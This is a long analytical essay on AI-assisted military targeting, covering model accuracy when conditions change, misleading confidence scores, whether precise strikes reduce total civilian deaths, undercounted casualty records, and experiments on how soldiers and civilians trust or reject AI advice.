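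Performance dropped in the Philippines because the models had learned to pick out people against dusty yellow ground, and now the people were walking in front of thick green jungle. Conditions changed again in Ukraine, where there was snow and some Russian tanks had lost their turrets. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from disaster relief: a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is very different. It adds that operators cannot always see when performance has dropped.

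Engineers can sometimes improve a system's accuracy quickly. Bateman and Manson recount that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Americans gathered more satellite images and retrained Maven's algorithms overnight, using the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv, and the software started to find things. A test result from before the retraining would soon have understated the software's accuracy. Viveros Álvarez argues more generally that advertised success rates can mislead because some systems keep learning from new data, which keeps changing the rate.

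An analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, but Pierson explains that targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian models. That takes detailed labels, which go out of date as enemies modify their equipment and use camouflage, and secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining. Pierson still considers the technology mature, and blames its slow spread on institutions that hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts. These views are compatible if software is already good at finding vehicles but much less dependable at identifying the exact type.

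Image recognition can classify a building correctly by its appearance even when the records of who uses it are wrong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to ageing target databases.

To measure accuracy, testers need to know the right answers. In war they often don't, so they may have to score the software against human analysts' labels for the images. That test measures agreement with the analysts. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect system would score 90 per cent, and a system that reproduced all the analysts' mistakes would score 100 per cent. Training a single Maven algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, which gives analysts many chances to make mistakes.

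Reliable answers to grade an AI against are hard to produce even in peacetime. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote simple questions to test AI models. They discarded 115 of the 251 groups of questions that people had found easy, after an audit found ambiguous wording, wrong answers and similar defects. There may be no meaningful way to test forecasts of an enemy's behaviour. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found that few tactical or operational models had been adequately validated, other than those based on physics.

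### Confidence scores

Many systems attach a confidence score to each finding. A score of 90 per cent is a probability only if about 90 per cent of the findings with that score turn out to be right, though it is easy to read any score as one. Developers can check the scores against test data and adjust them, but the adjustment may fail when conditions change.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes such a failure in an experimental program, which Air Force Times dates to 2021. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its own confidence was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training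 data.

Scores can also mislead when only the base rate changes. Suppose a system's scores are accurate on a test set in which half the cases are targets, so a score of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1 that the case is a target. In a population where 1 per cent are targets, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The same evidence then gives odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 per cent, but an officer's screen would still show 90 per cent.

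Pierson reports that US forces and intelligence agencies have little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores or how errors pass from one analytic product into the next. In Pierson's experience, this makes organisations cautious, so they fall back on manual review. An organisation in more of a hurry could instead accept the scores without checking them.

### One good demonstration

Senior people often meet these systems at a demonstration, where conditions may be easy. In the Army's first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm had to find an inflatable tank in the open on an American base, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In 2025 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, saw evidence that algorithms meant for drones could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. According to Bateman and Manson,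 the effort then partly failed because it was very difficult to put the software on many different kinds of drone.

Success in the field can be just as hard to interpret. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, interviewed Manson about Maven's early use in Somalia. The software examined each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and it picked up everything. Analysts soon stopped using it. After some adjustments, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, and even sceptics began to change their minds. This was evidence that the software could detect things people missed, but not that it had stopped producing the false alarms that had helped to drive analysts away. Manson says the system remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

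Kelly and colleagues tested whether AI models that answer a question correctly once can do so consistently. They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right on four tries at each of the four variants, 16 answers in all, the five models' average fell to 86 per cent. Yet each of the five could get at least one answer right in every group, so a presenter who could try again could have made any of them look perfect.

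If all 16 answers had been independent, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would have passed only about 61 per cent of the groups. The models did better because many of their failures were repeated failures on the same question. Across the four versions in a group, however, a model's failures were nearly independent. When one of the 12 best models failed somewhere in a group, it usually failed on only one version and got the other three right every time. A correct answer about one photograph therefore does not guarantee a correct answer about a very similar one.

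Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects, and they repeatedly had difficulty with partly hidden objects. Extra reasoning did little to help on visual tasks. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high added 3 percentage points on these tasks, compared with 42 on mathematical and symbolic ones.

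These results do not estimate the error rate of any targeting system. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, many of the images were AI-generated, and the models were general-purpose ones. People also made mistakes. Individual volunteers answered about 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' score on a single try. The researchers did not test whether people were consistent across the variants.

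Asking a different company's model to check the answer would catch some of these errors, but the models often failed on the same version of a question. In one group, 15 of the 18 failed on the same version. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compared people and models on questions about images, found less overlap. Of 518 questions that at least 85 per cent of participants got right, all eleven strong models solved 261, and only two were missed by nine or more models. So most failures were scattered among the models, and a second model would often have disagreed with the one that was wrong.

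A minister who has watched a system succeed once can infer very little about its accuracy. A system that is right only 25 per cent of the time, like the Air Force program after its change of sensor, has a 68 per cent chance of at least one success in four attempts. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time has about a one in three chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

False alarms are even harder to judge, because a demonstration usually includes few harmless cases. If the presenters ran System A on the records of 20 non-combatants, it would have a 36 per cent chance of flagging none of them, compared with 98 per cent for System B. Telling the two systems apart takes a much larger test, and a minister who bought System A after a flawless demonstration could get a list of 58,500 people, most of them civilians.

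## Whether more precise targeting saves lives

Even if nearly everything a more precise system flags is a real target, civilian deaths still depend on who is near each target when the bomb lands and on how many targets commanders decide to strike. Advocates of military AI have a serious argument that it could protect civilians. Most of that argument concerns individual strikes, but people can easily mistake it for a claim about a whole war.

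### How software could protect civilians

Much of the best evidence comes from CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military and has studied about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, used this work to look for ways AI might help. In about half the cases in Afghanistan, US forces had mistaken civilians for the target, although they had assumed that the civilians were hurt because they were near real targets. When the target was real, most of the harm was unexpected. For example, families were hiding in a building that looked empty, or someone walked into the area just before impact. Drone operators made such surprises more likely by zooming in at the last moment, which narrowed their view.

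Lewis and Ilachinski propose four kinds of alert. Software could warn that a new person has entered the target area, or that the scene has changed since staff estimated the collateral damage, perhaps because another car is now beside the house. It could warn that the vehicle on the screen is not the one the drone was following earlier. It could also point out a red cross or red crescent that the crew has missed, a function that Australia's armed forces have found useful in field experiments.

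They apply these ideas to an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. US officials announced that the strike had stopped a suicide bomber, but the driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, some of them children. An alert about people in the courtyard might have made the crew pause. When analysts studied a suspect's movements, they looked for visits to suspected enemy sites but had no matching process for visits that pointed to innocence, such as the car's reported stop at a humanitarian organisation.

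Palantir has built a tool that makes operators search the area around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and homes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the tool always consults the No Strike List, a worldwide register of protected sites. Because the list can be out of date, Palantir wants to add sources such as phone locations and aid workers' reports. The protection depends heavily on the customer, who chooses the search radius, the other data and how often to run the check.

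Better estimates of blast effects could also save lives. Thorne (2020), in *Warriors and War Algorithms*, argues that AI could model a weapon's effects and reveal harm that planners would otherwise miss. Current estimates can certainly be improved. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that a collateral damage estimate describes a single moment and relies on a standard statistical model, even though war disrupts people's routines. Militaries do not correct these models with the results of actual strikes.

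Faster analysis could also leave more time to question a first judgment. In one of CNA's cases, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected that they were planting a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the people were children. Thorne cites Lucas Kunce, a Marine whose team killed a man they thought was throwing a grenade. The man was holding a shoe, and Kunce believes that AI tools might have prevented the mistake.

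Software does not get tired, either. Arquilla harshly criticizes AI-aided bombing in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* but grants that AI does not become bored or sloppy with repetition. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) suggests that general-purpose models could fill gaps in human thinking that lead to civilian harm, as long as they supplement analysts rather than replace them. Nobody seems to have measured how many civilian deaths result from analysts' exhaustion.

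Holding fire can also lead to deaths. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules had once made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people had died as a result.

The evidence about why civilians die is strong, and software that detects a child at the edge of the picture would probably have some value. There is much less evidence that such software has reduced deaths in war. In CNA's best-documented success, which did not depend on AI, its analysis led commanders in Afghanistan to change their rules for air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm then fell by 20 per cent within a year.

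CNA (2024) also traces civilian harm to failures that image recognition would not fix, including poor communication and false assumptions. Lewis warned in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that AI could speed up errors from unchallenged assumptions if it only copies current military tasks. Lewis added that militaries do not get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

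### Three meanings of precision

Calling a strike on a warehouse "precise" can be understood in different ways, and each claim needs different evidence. A pilot might mean that the bomb landed three metres from its aim point. An intelligence officer might mean that the warehouse held missiles. Someone listening to the news may understand that few civilians died.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still go wrong |
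|---|---|---|
| The bomb hit its aim point | Distance between the aim point and the impact | The warehouse held fertiliser, and the dead were its workers |
| The aim point was the right one | Proof that the warehouse held missiles | The explosion killed families in the flats next door |
| The campaign harmed few civilians | A count of the dead across all strikes | The count missed people buried in the rubble |

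Good figures are easiest to get for the first claim, because engineers can measure miss distances on a test range. They cannot measure there how many civilians a campaign will kill. Unlike guided bombs, AI targeting offers help in choosing the aim point. Lewis and Ilachinski note that a guided bomb does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for the enemy.

Officials often conflate precise strikes with low civilian casualties. *Seeing Through the Rubble* (2020), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX and Airwars, which tracks civilian harm from bombing, quotes a statement on behalf of the US-led coalition against Islamic State. The speaker said the coalition struck only valid military targets, challenged anyone to find "a more precise air campaign in the history of warfare", and said the goal was zero human casualties. A listener could easily mistake the claim about precision for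 evidence of how many people died. PAX and Airwars conclude that precision is not a key determinant of civilian harm in cities, because even fairly precise explosives have effects beyond the target.

A strike can technically be precise if it hits its intended target. The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that precision becomes a misleading measure if AI also leads to more violence overall.

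### Strikes multiplied by deaths per strike

The number of civilians killed by strikes is a simple product:

Civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

In a hypothetical example, an air force without AI carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.5 civilians each, or 50 in total. With AI, it carries out 400 strikes that kill an average of 0.2 each, or 80 in total. The total rises by 60 per cent even though the average strike kills 60 per cent fewer civilians. Greater precision saves 30 lives in the first 100 strikes, but the 300 extra strikes kill 60 people.

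The two totals are equal when the new number of strikes is 250, since 250 × 0.2 = 50. The software saves lives only if the number of strikes stays below that, and more people die if it goes higher. More generally, if software cuts deaths per strike by a share *r*, the gain disappears once the number of strikes has grown by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *r*).

| Cut in deaths per strike | Growth in strikes that cancels it |
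|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

The extra strikes may differ from the earlier ones. A commander who begins with important targets far from houses will later be left with targets that are less important or closer to houses. In the example, total civilian deaths would stay at 50 only if the 300 extra strikes killed an average of 0.1 civilians each, half the average for the first 100.

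A longer list of targets does not necessarily lead to more strikes. If an air force has enough bombs for only 100 strikes, software that finds 400 targets lets the commander pick the 100 with the fewest civilians nearby. Whether AI raises or lowers civilian deaths therefore depends partly on what limited the number of strikes before it was introduced.

Caution sometimes limited how often commanders struck. Planners told Deptula in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because the rules for some targets required certainty that there would be no collateral damage. If software can provide enough assurance in minutes, it may protect civilians in each strike but also lead commanders to strike more often.

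At other times, a shortage of targets has limited strikes. In July 2026, the head of US Central Command reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to O'Connor. Software that adds new targets to such a list removes that limit.

Advocates could reply that intense bombing shortens wars. A campaign of 100 strikes a month at 0.5 civilian deaths each kills 500 civilians over ten months, while one of 400 strikes a month at 0.2 deaths each kills 160 if it ends the war in two months. They may be right, but Iran is a discouraging example. The United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 of the 13,000 targets in the first 24 hours, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in the region almost nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with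 victory. A slower campaign might have lasted even longer, so this war alone cannot show whether intense bombing shortens wars.

### Lawful strikes and restraint

The law might not prevent such an increase from going too far, as Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, drawing on an article written with another legal scholar, Yuval Shany. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, forbids some attacks, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, and permits others, but it never obliges an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back from lawful attacks because they seemed wrong or unwise, or because the armies lacked the capacity to carry them out. Wars have therefore been less destructive than the law would have allowed.

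Decision-support systems loosen the limit that human capacity puts on the number of targets an army can find. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If an army struck every target in each case, deaths per strike would have to be about 99.5 per cent lower with the AI system to keep total deaths the same. These figures are illustrative, but the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) describes an Israeli tool that produced 200 target options in seconds, a job that would have taken many analysts several weeks.

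Every one of those strikes could be lawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders apply the rule to one attack at a time, so 400 strikes can each pass the test while the total harm to civilians keeps rising. Shereshevsky thinks the danger is greatest where the two sides hate each other, because moral and practical reasons for restraint are already weak there.

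Shereshevsky and Shany consider tightening the rule for strikes that rely on these systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. The second option would require lawyers to agree on what counts as high value. A defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians, which would undo some of the benefit.

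Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument rests on theory. He leaves open whether a bitter urban war would have been less destructive without the software, or whether the state would have bombed as widely as its human analysts could manage. A government set on heavy bombing could loosen its criteria or strike whole districts, and deaths per strike might then be higher than with AI. Reports from Gaza that Israel used AI tools to keep up the pace of strikes after exhausting its earlier target list are consistent with the first possibility, but Israel reportedly also raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, so the software's effect is hard to isolate. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* stresses that such thresholds are military judgements, which more accurate software would not change.

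### Earlier claims of precise war

Governments promised precise air campaigns before they used AI to choose targets, and investigators have since checked some of those promises on the ground. Democracy Now! reported in 2017 that, according to the coalition's own data, 89 of more than 14,000 air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq, or about one in 157, had killed civilians.

Khan and Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, tested that rate in an 18-month investigation that included going door to door in Mosul. They examined every air strike in three areas near the city that Islamic State had held, and found that about one in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the official rate. In one version of the sample, they counted at least 54 people killed in 15 of 65 strikes, an average of about 0.83 deaths across all 65. The sample included a town centre and a city district, so the rate was probably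 lower in open country, though claims of precision matter most in towns.

Official counts for the battle of Mosul as a whole were also low. According to Airwars, the coalition admitted killing at least 321 civilians there, while the Associated Press estimated that 9,000 to 11,000 civilians died, at least a third of them in bombardment by the coalition or Iraqi forces. That implies at least 3,000 deaths from bombardment. The coalition's figure excludes people killed by Iraqi forces, but that may explain only part of the gap.

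The New York Times later obtained the Pentagon's records of civilian casualty claims. Officials had dismissed many allegations after hardly any evaluation. Reporters who visited a sample of the sites found hundreds of civilian deaths missing from the military's count, which was then 1,417 for Iraq and Syria.

In the Syrian city of Raqqa, much of the harm came from decisions that no targeting software would have changed. The coalition trapped civilians by surrounding the city, and its reliance on air strikes made it hard to learn where they were sheltering. Military Times (2022) reported that RAND, which studied the battle, did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war. According to RAND's account, reprinted in Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently's *Civilian Casualties*, the United States had promised the most precise air war in history. By the end of the battle, as many as 80 per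 cent of Raqqa's buildings were uninhabitable.

Khan and Gopal disproved the official account of how rarely coalition strikes killed civilians. Even so, unguided bombs would probably have killed more people in Mosul, and the coalition's campaign may have been more precise than earlier ones.

The undercounting would also affect AI trained on the coalition's records to predict civilian harm. The predictions would reflect the recorded rate of one strike in 157 killing civilians, whereas a ground survey found a rate of one in five. Better algorithms would not fix this, because the deaths are missing from the data.

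The 2026 campaign in Iran is already producing similar disputes. Dorsey and Moffett cite reports of around 1,700 civilian deaths. Divided by 13,000 targets, that is about 0.13 deaths per target, far below the 0.83 per strike in the sample from Iraq. These figures would be weak evidence for an official claiming that AI saves lives or for a critic disputing it. The deaths and the targets may not cover the same period or forces, an attack on one target can involve several strikes, and reports made during a war usually miss some of the dead.

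### Records that would test the claim

In Afghanistan, the international force kept a spreadsheet of incidents that harmed civilians, with the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of people harmed in each. CNA used it to track the number of civilians harmed and the share of strikes that harmed civilians. In January 2011, its analysts noticed that this share was rising for several types of operation. They alerted headquarters, which changed its practices, and the share fell.

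Such records can also expose measures that backfire. Forces in Afghanistan banned warning shots because a few had hurt civilians. CNA found that the ban increased civilian harm overall because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers.

To test whether AI targeting saves lives, a military would need to record every strike, including those that appeared to harm nobody. For each strike, it would need to note what the software contributed, how many civilian deaths staff expected, how long they spent checking, and which weapon they used. It would also need a list of the targets people rejected, since a system that proposes many bad targets may look safe only because its users are careful.

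Investigators would then visit a random sample of the sites. If one strike in five killed civilians without the software and one in ten with it, about 200 strikes with the software and 200 without it would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the military relied on records like the coalition's, in which only one strike in 157 killed civilians, it would need more than 7,000 of each to have the same chance of detecting a halving.

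Comparing strikes made with and without the software would be misleading if staff used it mainly for hurried strikes, or mainly for easy ones. A military could reduce this problem by giving the software to units in random order. It would also have to compare how many strikes each unit carried out before and after receiving the software, because a study of deaths per strike alone would miss any extra strikes. Even this would not show whether the software had shortened or prolonged the war.

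The United States has been losing its ability to do this work. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme in 2025 that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine that year and scrapped its database of civilian harm. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the Minab school. The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

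## Experiments on trust in military AI advice

The effect of a decision-support system depends on how people respond to its advice. A drone crew may ignore an alert about a child in the courtyard, for example, or someone may accept a wrong entry on a target list. Researchers in the United States, Israel and Australia have recently published four sets of experiments on this question, and the results seem to conflict. American civilians usually deferred to a robot that gave random advice. Cadets at West Point followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of their age. Israeli military personnel trusted a targeting system less than they trusted human analysts, and Australian trainee officers hardly responded to AI labels.

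### Why people might defer to a machine

Jovchevski and colleagues describe two causes of automation bias, one of which is the wish to save effort. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that decision-support software appeals to this wish by offering ready-made answers. If the wish to save effort is the main cause, automation bias should be most common when checking the software's answers takes a lot of work.

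People may also defer because they doubt their own judgement. This is often sensible when the adviser's judgement is better, but it becomes a bias when doubt makes people accept advice regardless of how good the adviser is.

The other cause Jovchevski and colleagues set out is overtrust, which computers may encourage because their answers look objective and precise. If overtrust is the cause, people should be more likely to follow advice from a machine than the same advice from a human.

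A long record of success could make people less watchful even if they judge that record correctly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 correct findings in a row has little reason to check the next one. The more accurate system may still be safer overall. Suppose an old system makes ten errors in 100 findings and its users catch half of them, while a new system makes two and its users catch neither. Fewer errors still get through with the new system, two instead of five.

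Accepting advice can also spread the blame for a decision. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people avoid guilt, often without realising it, by sharing responsibility with a machine or the chain of command. This would make people defer more as the stakes rise, but research on algorithm aversion suggests the opposite. According to Shereshevsky, people are often reluctant to rely on machines in high-risk settings, and legal scholars who write about targeting have largely overlooked this.

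### Deferring when unsure

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) designed a task to leave people unsure of what they had seen. Participants took a simulated drone to 12 sites. At each site, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each. Four had a tick, marking enemies, and four had a tilde, marking civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They rated their confidence before and after the robot's advice.

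The robot told participants that it could process such images but might be wrong. In fact it could not process images, and it disagreed in half the rounds regardless of whether the participant was right. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that letting enemies go would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

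The first experiment involved 135 university students, and the second involved 423 American adults who took part online.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

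After the robot disagreed, the online adults were less accurate than if they had tossed a coin.

Doubt about their own answers explains part of this. Students who changed their answer had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Those who changed were still only 48 out of 100 confident afterward, so they followed the robot without being convinced by it. Belief in the robot's competence seems to have mattered too. The online adults rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and those who rated it further above themselves changed their answers more often. However, they gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it.

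The robot's appearance made little difference. Adults who took part online deferred to a talking humanoid in 68 per cent of disagreements and to a machine that showed its answers in a text box in 65 per cent. Students deferred to a robot on a screen about as often as to one in the room.

Participants in both experiments became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. In a headquarters, such false reassurance would be hard to detect because it would not change anyone's decision.

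Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. The participants did trust a robot without good evidence that it was accurate. But most people would assume that researchers had not paired them with a machine that guessed, and participants had little chance of discovering otherwise, because nobody told them who had been right. A perfect robot would have disagreed with a typical student in about three of the 12 rounds. This one disagreed in six, but students who did not know their own accuracy could not easily tell that this was too many. The experiments also had no human adviser, so participants might have deferred to a person just as often.

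The researchers did not try to recruit soldiers, and they stress that the task does not resemble real military target identification. It better models a narrower situation, in which someone has seen the evidence briefly, cannot look again, and has to choose between a poor memory of it and a machine's answer.

### When people can check for themselves

Kahn and colleagues reused the aircraft-identification task from the nine-country study, in which participants received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets took part, and the researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the plane's wings and tail against a guide and so had a better chance of catching the algorithm's mistakes.

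In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 20 times out of 516 (3.9 per cent), and the comparison group 143 times out of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). The paper also reports rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, from a statistical model (a regression) that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI, and background in AI.

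The two sets of figures differ mainly in their denominators. The lower figures are based on every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The regression uses only rounds with wrong advice. About half the advice was wrong, so leaving out the other rounds roughly doubles both rates, to 7.8 per cent (20 errors in 258 rounds) and 18.0 per cent (143 errors in 796 rounds). A commander who wants to know how often wrong advice misleads an operator should use the higher figures.

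Even those figures may understate the gap between the groups. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets probably started with more right answers because they had scored 77 per cent during practice, while the comparison group had scored 52 per cent.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and the responsible use of AI, and the cadets scored much higher on knowledge of AI than the comparison group. They were also more sceptical. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the comparison group leaned towards agreeing. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training reduced the cadets' automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In their regression, neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who followed wrong advice, which is weak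 evidence against knowledge of AI being the reason.

The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were 72 per cent male, while the comparison group was 43 per cent male and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen. The comparison group did the task in 2022, before chatbots became widespread. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying planes requires no knowledge of technology and, less convincingly, that the average person has probably not learned much about AI since.

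Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, and giving weight to testing is sensible. But the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and a vendor with a flattering test report could exploit that response.

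Checking was easier still in the Australian experiments, which Dobos and colleagues ran in 2024 with 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy. Participants played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote-controlled weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and could shoot by clicking a mouse. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels imitating those of Athena AI, a commercial system that draws a box around an object and names it. Some of these labels were wrong.

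Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often participants chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues think that participants relied on their own eyes, which they had trusted all their lives, instead of an unfamiliar tool. The researchers had also warned participants that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer paper on the same experiments, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

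That confidence was not always justified. In one series of clips, the stranger came out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera. If the researchers used an ordinary logit model, their estimates for the clearer footage imply that participants chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when the stranger had a camera. So participants probably shot many strangers holding cameras, and correct labels did not measurably help. In the other series, with a gun and a phone, participants nearly always chose correctly, so the labels could add little.

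The experiments were also too small to rule out a useful effect. For the clearer cabin footage, the margin of error is wide enough that correct labels could have raised participants' average accuracy on a given kind of clip from, say, 50 per cent to 60, or lowered it to 40.

### Human advice and machine advice

If people overrate machines in particular, they should prefer a machine's advice to a human's. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested this in *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026). They built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants received intelligence from either the replica or human intelligence officers, then decided whether to approve a strike.

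Participants were more willing to approve strikes on human advice than on AI advice, especially when expected collateral damage was high. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The gap shrank when participants saw more of the information behind a recommendation. The abstract, which Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes a reduction in algorithm aversion, whereas Shereshevsky writes that the extra detail eliminated the gap. Both descriptions could be accurate if the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

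The study had many military participants, so it is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to AI. The West Point cadets also had no clear preference, and changed their answers about as often after advice from a human as from an algorithm. Neither result suggests that military personnel see machines as better judges than people.

However, people can prefer human advice and still rely too much on AI. The project's web page, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a key question as whether people defer more to intelligence from AI or from human analysts. Suppose half of all proposed strikes are justified, and officers approve 80 per cent of those proposed by analysts and 70 per cent of those proposed by AI. The officers trust the AI less than the analysts but still approve too many of its strikes.

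A smaller gap is therefore not necessarily an improvement. If extra detail makes officers approve more of the AI system's strikes, decisions improve only if those strikes are justified. The researchers found that the detail encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, which is a good sign but does not guarantee correct decisions.

Decisions may depend on who reviews the advice as well as on its source. According to a reader's summary below Schneier's post, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy were more likely to approve strikes. Officers using the same software could therefore make quite different decisions.

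### How common aversion is, and what it costs

Kahn and colleagues also tried to measure algorithm aversion, which they defined as failing to follow the AI's advice when it was right. They report rates of 44.4 per cent for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the comparison group, much higher than the rates of automation bias. They conclude that participants were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

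Their counts cast doubt on this conclusion. The AI would have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers counted 229 cases of aversion. If all of these were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten of these easy rounds, although they had got 77 per cent right in practice. The count therefore seems to include many rounds in which the cadet kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed, which is not aversion. If so, the figures cannot show that aversion was more common than automation bias, or that the two groups were equally averse. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

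The Israeli experiments are better evidence that aversion exists because they compared similar decisions made with different advisers. They do not show how often people reject correct advice.

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The case shows why aversion to automated advice is not always the safer error. An officer who distrusts a recommendation to strike will probably hold fire and may let a real target escape, but one who distrusts a warning that the target is civilian may kill people the software could have saved.

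In the robot experiments, participants were less likely to change their answer if they had first identified the people at a site as civilians. Holbrook and colleagues infer that it may be harder to persuade people to harm someone than to persuade them not to. That would be reassuring if it held for soldiers in combat, but it might not, because an officer who spares a suspected enemy may be putting comrades at risk.

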